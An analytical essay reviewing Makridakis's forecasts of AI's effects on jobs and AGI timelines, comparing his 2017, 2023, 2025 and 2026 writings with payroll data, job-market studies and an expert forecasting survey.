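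Another proposal in the paper looks more promising. Firms would record the meetings in which managers adjust forecasts, keep the reason for each proposed adjustment, and later compare the proposals with actual sales. A firm could then learn, for example, that its sales manager's upward adjustments improve forecasts before promotions but worsen them at other times. No collection of papers contains that information. The records would also provide many attempts with known results, which are what have made model training work so well in mathematics and coding.

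### The argument from the Luddites

Makridakis, Petropoulos and Kang describe two opposing views of ChatGPT's effect on jobs. One is that it will remain a tool for doing inefficient work more efficiently, and the other is that society must prepare for a coming storm. They side with the optimists, based on history. They write that the Luddites, English textile workers of the 1810s, broke machines because they feared massive unemployment, but that new technologies went on to create more jobs than they destroyed and "LLMs will not be an exception". They allow that it may take some time before people fully exploit the advantages.

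The record supports some optimism, but it is short. *Workforce in motion*, a report by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy McKinsey, names steam, electricity and computers as the earlier technologies that raised the same question. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how much we can infer from three cases. If we start with no view about how often technology leads to more jobs, and it has done so *n* times out of *n*, the probability that it will do so next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For three cases that is 80%. Counting ten technologies instead would give 92%, which still leaves an 8% chance of an exception.

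Total employment is also a poor measure of what happened to the people whose work disappeared. A skilled weaver who lost his trade gained nothing when a factory hired someone else. The Luddites could have been right that machines would destroy their own livelihoods, even if they were wrong about jobs in the country as a whole.

A more serious difficulty is that AI may leave workers with fewer jobs to move to than earlier machines did. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) attributes continued employment after past waves of technology to "the generality of human capability". A machine took over one kind of task, and people moved to others that it could not do. If AI can do most mental tasks, it can also do many of the tasks that people would move to.

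The best reply is that human wants have no fixed limit. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 1,000 units, and AI lets each of them make 25% more, so the price falls by 20%. The firm then needs only 88 workers if customers buy 10% more, but 112 if they buy 40% more. Even if customers buy only 10% more, they have money left over, which they will spend on something else that someone has to provide. People may also prefer a human nurse, teacher or musician even when a machine could do the work.

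Ramírez and colleagues also think the American economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces, with much of the growth in healthcare, construction and management. They estimate that about 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and that only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. This is a consultancy's projection, and it assumes that people will remain better or cheaper than machines at the growing jobs. The argument that new wants will create new jobs needs the same assumption, and the dispute depends on whether it is true. We can't settle that from history, because no earlier machine came close to doing most mental work.

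The authors' prediction is also hard to test. They give no date, no number of jobs and no measure of employment. If employment fell for ten years, they could still say that the advantages had not yet arrived. One of the journal's reviewers understandably declined to judge the paper's outlook. Makridakis, who also forecast AI's effect on jobs in 2017 and 2025, has spent four decades running competitions that require numerical forecasts. A testable version might have been that the share of working-age adults with a job would be at least as high in 2033 as in 2023.

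### Jobs since ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, an American payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, at the same firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using ratings of how much a language model could help with each occupation's tasks. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. They therefore see no sign of widespread job losses.

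The exception is workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers. Firms mostly reduced hiring of young people rather than dismissing them, and the falls are concentrated where people use AI to do tasks in place of a worker.

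The researchers call these patterns descriptive. The gap persists when they leave out technology firms or allow for rising interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. In a summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they say they don't know whether the trend will accelerate, stabilise or reverse.

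The study's sample also limits what we can learn from it about the Luddite question. The main sample contains only firms that existed throughout the period, and such firms tend to grow faster than average, so 6% is probably too favourable a figure for the whole economy. The sample also leaves out jobs at new firms, where one might expect to find some of the work that AI creates. The researchers found similar patterns when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but they warn that ADP's customers may not fully represent new businesses.

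An overview by SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, cites studies that found similar weakness in the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was available for only one month of that year, which is a reason for caution about attributing the weakness to AI.

Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026), by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, finds that permanent hires in France since the end of 2022 have fallen more among young people in the occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 hires a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts are also ending, which lets firms hire less without shrinking, and firms that use AI intensively do not differ significantly from others in total employment. The French data therefore show that it has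 become harder for young people to get hired, but give no clear sign that AI has reduced the number of jobs.

The largest estimate of missing jobs comes from the Burning Glass Institute, an American labour-research organisation, and a group called RAISE US. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer than if employment had kept to its 2005 to 2019 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

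The total rose by 3.7 million, so someone who looked only at that figure would miss the fall among white-collar workers and conclude that Makridakis and colleagues had been right so far. But these figures don't show that AI created the 4.4 million jobs or removed the 700,000. The 1.5 million is even weaker evidence, because it depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. The researchers point to higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

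They also found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. The share barely changed in the economy as a whole. If firms hire fewer beginners now, they will have fewer experienced people to promote later, and employment totals may not reflect that for years.

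## How the paper compares with Makridakis's scenarios of 2017

*Large Language Models* doesn't mention the four scenarios for AI that Makridakis set out in 2017, and the article that contains them isn't among its 16 references. He therefore didn't present the 2023 paper as an update, and readers can only infer whether he changed his mind. Any such inference is uncertain, because he wrote the later paper with Petropoulos and Kang, and little more than a paragraph of it deals with the questions that fill the 2017 article.

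### What Makridakis learned from his 1995 forecast

In *The forthcoming Artificial Intelligence (AI) revolution*, Makridakis (2017) first checked his own 1995 forecast, also published in *Futures*, of how computers and telecommunications would change society by 2015. He had expected people to use one computer, wirelessly and from anywhere, for video calls, films, music, shopping, banking, medical advice and news. All of this happened, but he had not foreseen the reach of the Internet, which he recalls as text-only at the time, or smartphones, search engines and social networks.

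Makridakis grades one of his predictions generously, counting as correct his claim that by 2015 there would be "little need for people to do repetitive manual or mental tasks". Later in the 2017 article he cites McKinsey's estimate that machines could take over 69% of data processing and 78% of predictable physical work, so people must still have been doing a lot of repetitive work.

Makridakis concluded that one should not extrapolate in a straight line, because inventions spread faster and faster. By his count, it took more than 200 years to go from the first workable steam engine to Henry Ford's affordable car of 1908, 20 years from the first computer to IBM's mass-produced System/360, and ten from the first handheld mobile call to a commercial launch. The trend depends heavily on the starting dates he chose. Ford's car ran on petrol, and Makridakis's table dates Otto's internal combustion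 engine to 1876. Counting from then gives 32 years, which is not so different from the computer's 20.

Makridakis expected AI to reach human intelligence in the 2030s. He also thought its impact over the next twenty years would probably exceed that of the industrial and digital revolutions combined. Earlier machines had taken over routine manual tasks and computers routine mental ones, but AI could take over practically all mental tasks.

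### The four scenarios

Makridakis then asked what people would do once computers and robots could perform practically every task as well as humans can, and much more cheaply. He sorted the answers he found into those of optimists, pessimists, pragmatists and doubters.

The optimists follow the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected computers to reach human intelligence around 2029 and predicted a "Singularity" by 2045, after which people and machines would no longer be clearly distinct. Genetic technology would slow or reverse ageing, nanotechnology would turn cheap materials into almost any product, and robots would do the work. The optimists see no limit to AI's progress because researchers can build on each other's open software, and because programs will learn to apply old lessons to new situations and eventually to write better programs. Makridakis compares this world with ancient Athens,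 where citizens philosophised and exercised while slaves did practically all the work. He leaves readers to decide whether it would be a good one.

Among the pessimists are the computer scientist Bill Joy, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Joy argues that people could become dependent on machines without the machines rebelling. As society's problems become more complex and machines make better decisions than people do, people hand over one decision after another, until they are afraid to choose for themselves. Harari adds that the machines need not be conscious, since passengers have good reason to prefer a self-driving car if it causes fewer accidents.

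Makridakis gives this view the most space and extends the driving example himself, suggesting that legislators may forbid or restrict human driving once self-driving cars are common. (In his manuscript of the article, he predicted that they would forbid it.) People would then have admitted that computers are superior, and he sees "no limits" to what they might hand over to computers next, including nuclear plants and economic policy. He even thinks that letting computers choose presidents "has its merits", though he doesn't expect anyone to accept the idea soon.

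The step from cars to presidents is weak. We can count accidents and agree that fewer is better, but voters disagree about what a good president would do, so no record of results could show that the computer chooses better. Joy's argument is more convincing for the great many decisions whose success can be measured, such as those in medical diagnosis or lending.

The pragmatists, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and the physicist Michio Kaku, believe that people can keep AI under control through regulation and open development. They want researchers to concentrate on systems that extend human abilities. Their example is chess, where the strongest players at the time, according to Makridakis, were people using laptops. As a last resort, a chip in every intelligent machine could shut it down.

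A partnership like this works only while the person still adds something. In Makridakis's own field, forecasting, managers who adjust a good statistical forecast sometimes make it worse. The chip, similarly, would help only if people noticed the danger in time and could manage without the machine, and Joy argues that by then they could not manage without it.

The main doubter is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that formal rules can't capture human expertise. He pointed to the predictions of the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who said in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty. Makridakis replies that IBM's Deep Blue did beat the chess champion in 1997, and that machines capable of all human work are not far off.

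But he gets the delays wrong. He says the chess forecast missed by 21 years, but Deep Blue won in 1997, 29 years after the 1968 deadline. He also says the forecast about work missed by about a decade, but its 1985 deadline had passed 32 years before he wrote. Both errors make the early enthusiasts' forecasts look more accurate than they were, which is unfortunate in an article that goes on to forecast human-level machines. Deep Blue is also a poor answer to Dreyfus, because it followed programmed rules in a game with fixed rules. Systems that learn from examples, as AlphaGo did with the board game Go and language models do with text, are a much better answer.

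Makridakis has more sympathy for the writer Nick Jankel, who argues that creativity means breaking rules and that no algorithm can therefore be creative. He calls Jankel "probably right" that computers will never produce disruptive innovations. It is hard to see how machines could reach human intelligence in the 2030s and still be unable to produce them. The mathematical proofs of 2026 also count against Jankel's general claim about creativity, although they are not commercial products.

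Makridakis assigns no probabilities to the four scenarios and does not choose between them. He concludes that the dangers are well understood and that there is "plenty of time" to deal with them, a surprisingly relaxed view for someone who expected human-level machines within about twenty years. He presented the same four groups in *Foresight*, in *Forecasting the Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI), Part 2 of 4* (Makridakis, 2018).

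### What differs between 2017 and 2023

Makridakis was less certain about jobs in 2017 than in 2023. He wrote that technology had so far created more jobs than it destroyed, but that unemployment might rise during a transitional period, and he called the eventual outcome "debatable". He reported an estimate that 47% of occupations were at risk, and the fear that AI's full effects might arrive within a decade, whereas those of the industrial revolution took two centuries. He discussed a guaranteed minimum income and higher taxes on the very rich. He also worried that developing countries would lose factories once robots became cheaper than their workers. In 2023 he and his co-authors discussed none of this and wrote confidently that language models would be no exception to the historical pattern.

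The change is smaller than those passages suggest. In 2017 Makridakis also predicted that new work for people such as personal trainers, coaches and nutritionists "will compensate for those lost", and in 2023 he and his co-authors allowed that the benefits might take time. The reasoning differs more. In 2017 he described AI as becoming, "for the first time, a serious competitor" to people, which is a strong objection to the argument from the Luddites. The 2023 paper does not answer that objection, although it came from Makridakis himself.

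The 2017 article spends pages on loss of human control, but the 2023 paper does not mention it. This is probably because Makridakis, Petropoulos and Kang were testing a chatbot that could not name the winner of the M5 competition, and nobody was planning to let it run something as dangerous as a nuclear plant. Their results still matter for Joy's argument. Joy assumed that people would hand decisions to machines because the machines decide better, but ChatGPT's mistakes were convincing enough that people might hand decisions to a machine that decides worse. Makridakis, Petropoulos and Kang sensibly advise users to check its answers, but do not discuss the risk further.

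They also give no date for human-level AI, and mention AGI only in a passing remark about models that learn on their own. Their view of creativity is closer to the 2017 scenarios, since their statement that ChatGPT does not generate new knowledge is consistent with Makridakis's earlier agreement with Jankel.

Two opposing views appear at the end of the 2023 paper, that ChatGPT is just a tool and that an AI storm is coming. They resemble those of the doubters and the pessimists only loosely. Dreyfus denied that machines could ever match human expertise, while someone who calls ChatGPT a tool may only be describing the current product, and a pragmatist could call it a tool too. The storm need not mean that machines take control, and Makridakis, Petropoulos and Kang discuss it as a fear about jobs. Their own view, that people adapt by "turning problems into opportunities", is closest to the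 optimists' but does not include Kurzweil's immortality or robot-made abundance.

### The revision of 2025

Makridakis and Michailidis (2025) revisit the 2017 article in *The Forthcoming AGI Revolution*, a preprint posted in August 2025. They say that Makridakis correctly expected AI to disrupt employment and business but "underestimated the rapid rise of large language models". The 2017 article confirms this, since it listed computer translation and self-driving cars for the 2020s but nothing like a chatbot that writes essays on request.

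They also say the 2017 article overlooked the scale of several social problems, including the concentration of wealth. That is too harsh, since Makridakis named greater inequality as one of the main dangers in his abstract. They do not cite the 2023 paper.

Their four new scenarios correspond fairly closely to the views of the optimists, pragmatists, pessimists and doubters, in the order of this table.

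| Scenario | What happens | Probability | Projected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utopian Synergy | AGI helps solve global problems and the benefits spread widely | 70% together with Regulated Progress | World GDP 10–15% higher by 2040 |
| Regulated Progress | AGI develops under strict international oversight | Included in the 70% above | $5 trillion added to world GDP by 2040, 500 million workers displaced |
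| AGI Dominance | Developers neglect safety and AGI escapes human control | 20% | 70% of jobs automated by 2040, 1 billion workers displaced |
| Developmental Stagnation | Technical or social barriers stop AGI | 10% | World GDP growth 5–7% lower by 2050 |

The probabilities are the main addition. Makridakis and Michailidis mention safety research, the EU's AI Act and open-source projects as reasons for the 70%, and competitive pressure as the reason for the 20%, but they give no calculation, survey or set of past cases that leads from these reasons to the numbers. They also do not divide the 70% between its two scenarios or set a date for deciding which one came true, so nobody could score the forecast the way forecasts are scored in the M competitions. The scenarios can also overlap, since a strictly regulated AGI could still put a billion people out of work.

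Outside the scenarios, Makridakis, Petropoulos and Kang say that AGI could automate 50–70% of current jobs within a decade. One of their two sources is the Frey and Osborne study behind the 2017 article's figure of 47%, which is below their range. The top of their range, 70% by about 2035, also fits badly with the table, where automation reaches 70% only by 2040 even in AGI Dominance, their worst scenario.

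Still, their outlook on jobs is clearly darker than that of the 2023 paper and hard to reconcile with its confidence. Even in Utopian Synergy, new jobs in creative work and in overseeing AGI could offset only 40% of those lost to automation. In Regulated Progress, retraining could move 70% of the 500 million displaced workers into AGI-supported roles, leaving 150 million without one.

It is difficult to know how much of this is Makridakis's considered opinion, because a chatbot wrote the first draft. The authors gave xAI's Grok 3 a title, an outline and Makridakis's papers of 1995 and 2017. Grok expanded the outline to about 2,000 words, and the authors built this up to just under 7,000 in about a month. They write that they chose to list Grok as a co-author, while acknowledging guidelines that exclude AI tools from authorship because the tools cannot take responsibility for the work.

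Their main complaint was that the references Grok suggested were "often fabricated yet convincingly appropriate", a fault that Makridakis, Petropoulos and Kang had ranked among the primary drawbacks of language models two years earlier. The later paper says the references were checked and corrected, but problems remain. For the claim that humanoid robots could cut production costs by up to 20%, it cites a 2021 article whose title, as given in the paper's reference list, is about Finland's basic income experiment. For several estimates of AGI's effect on world GDP, it cites a 2016 McKinsey article, which Makridakis had described in 2017 as a study of the work activities that machines could take over. The projections in the table therefore deserve little weight.

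### "Imminent" AGI and the expert panel

In *Forecasting the Impact of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026), an essay for *Foresight*, Makridakis examines what the "imminent arrival of AGI" means for management and for forecasters. *Oracle June 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the International Institute of Forecasters, which publishes *Foresight*, describes the essay as a follow-up to an honest and self-critical assessment of his 2017 and 2018 forecasts, and mentions two scenarios he proposed, "greatest partner" and "greatest peril". Both seem to assume that AI will be powerful, so the doubters' view doesn't obviously fit either.

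The magazine published six commentaries on the essay, and several concern the gap between building AGI and putting it to use. Robert Fildes considers what might slow AGI's spread and argues for more possibilities than Makridakis's two. Mostafa Bakr shows how AGI's course could depend on whether economies can absorb increasingly automated production. Davis Wu wants people to use the AI agents they already have instead of waiting for AGI. These commentaries usefully correct the idea that inventions spread ever faster, because AGI could exist for years before most firms reorganised their work around it.

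The other three are broader. Nikolaos Kourentzes responds to both Makridakis and Fildes on how AI will change economies and societies. Azul Garza and Renée Rosillo ask forecasters to question whose data and whose future count in their models, and Sevvandi Kandanaarachchi discusses AGI in relation to Kurzweil's Singularity. Makridakis replied in the last issue of the year and, according to Foresight (2026), reaffirmed his call to steer AGI responsibly. His position is closest to that of the pragmatists in his 2017 scenarios.

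Most experts do not expect AGI so soon, at least under a strict definition. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute surveyed its standing panel between 20 April and 11 May. It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel's members will agree that AGI exists and, if that happens, in which year. To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available and meet two conditions:

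- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century. If it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047. Because the years assume that AGI arrives this century, the experts' overall chance of AGI is about 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25) and about 40% by 2050. These figures are rough because they multiply medians that may come from different people.

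By that estimate, Makridakis's 2017 forecast of human-level machines in the 2030s has about a one-in-five chance of coming true. But his forecast didn't include a test as precise as the panel's. A system that did most office work well in 2035 might satisfy him and still not meet the panel's definition, because it was too expensive or fell short in a few occupations.

The panel may also be too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower. In the survey itself, for example, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had already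 reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Fast progress on software does not guarantee equally fast progress in every office occupation, and the panel's definition of AGI requires all of them. AGI in the 2030s is therefore quite possible, but Makridakis went well beyond what most of these experts expect when, in 2026, he called its arrival imminent.
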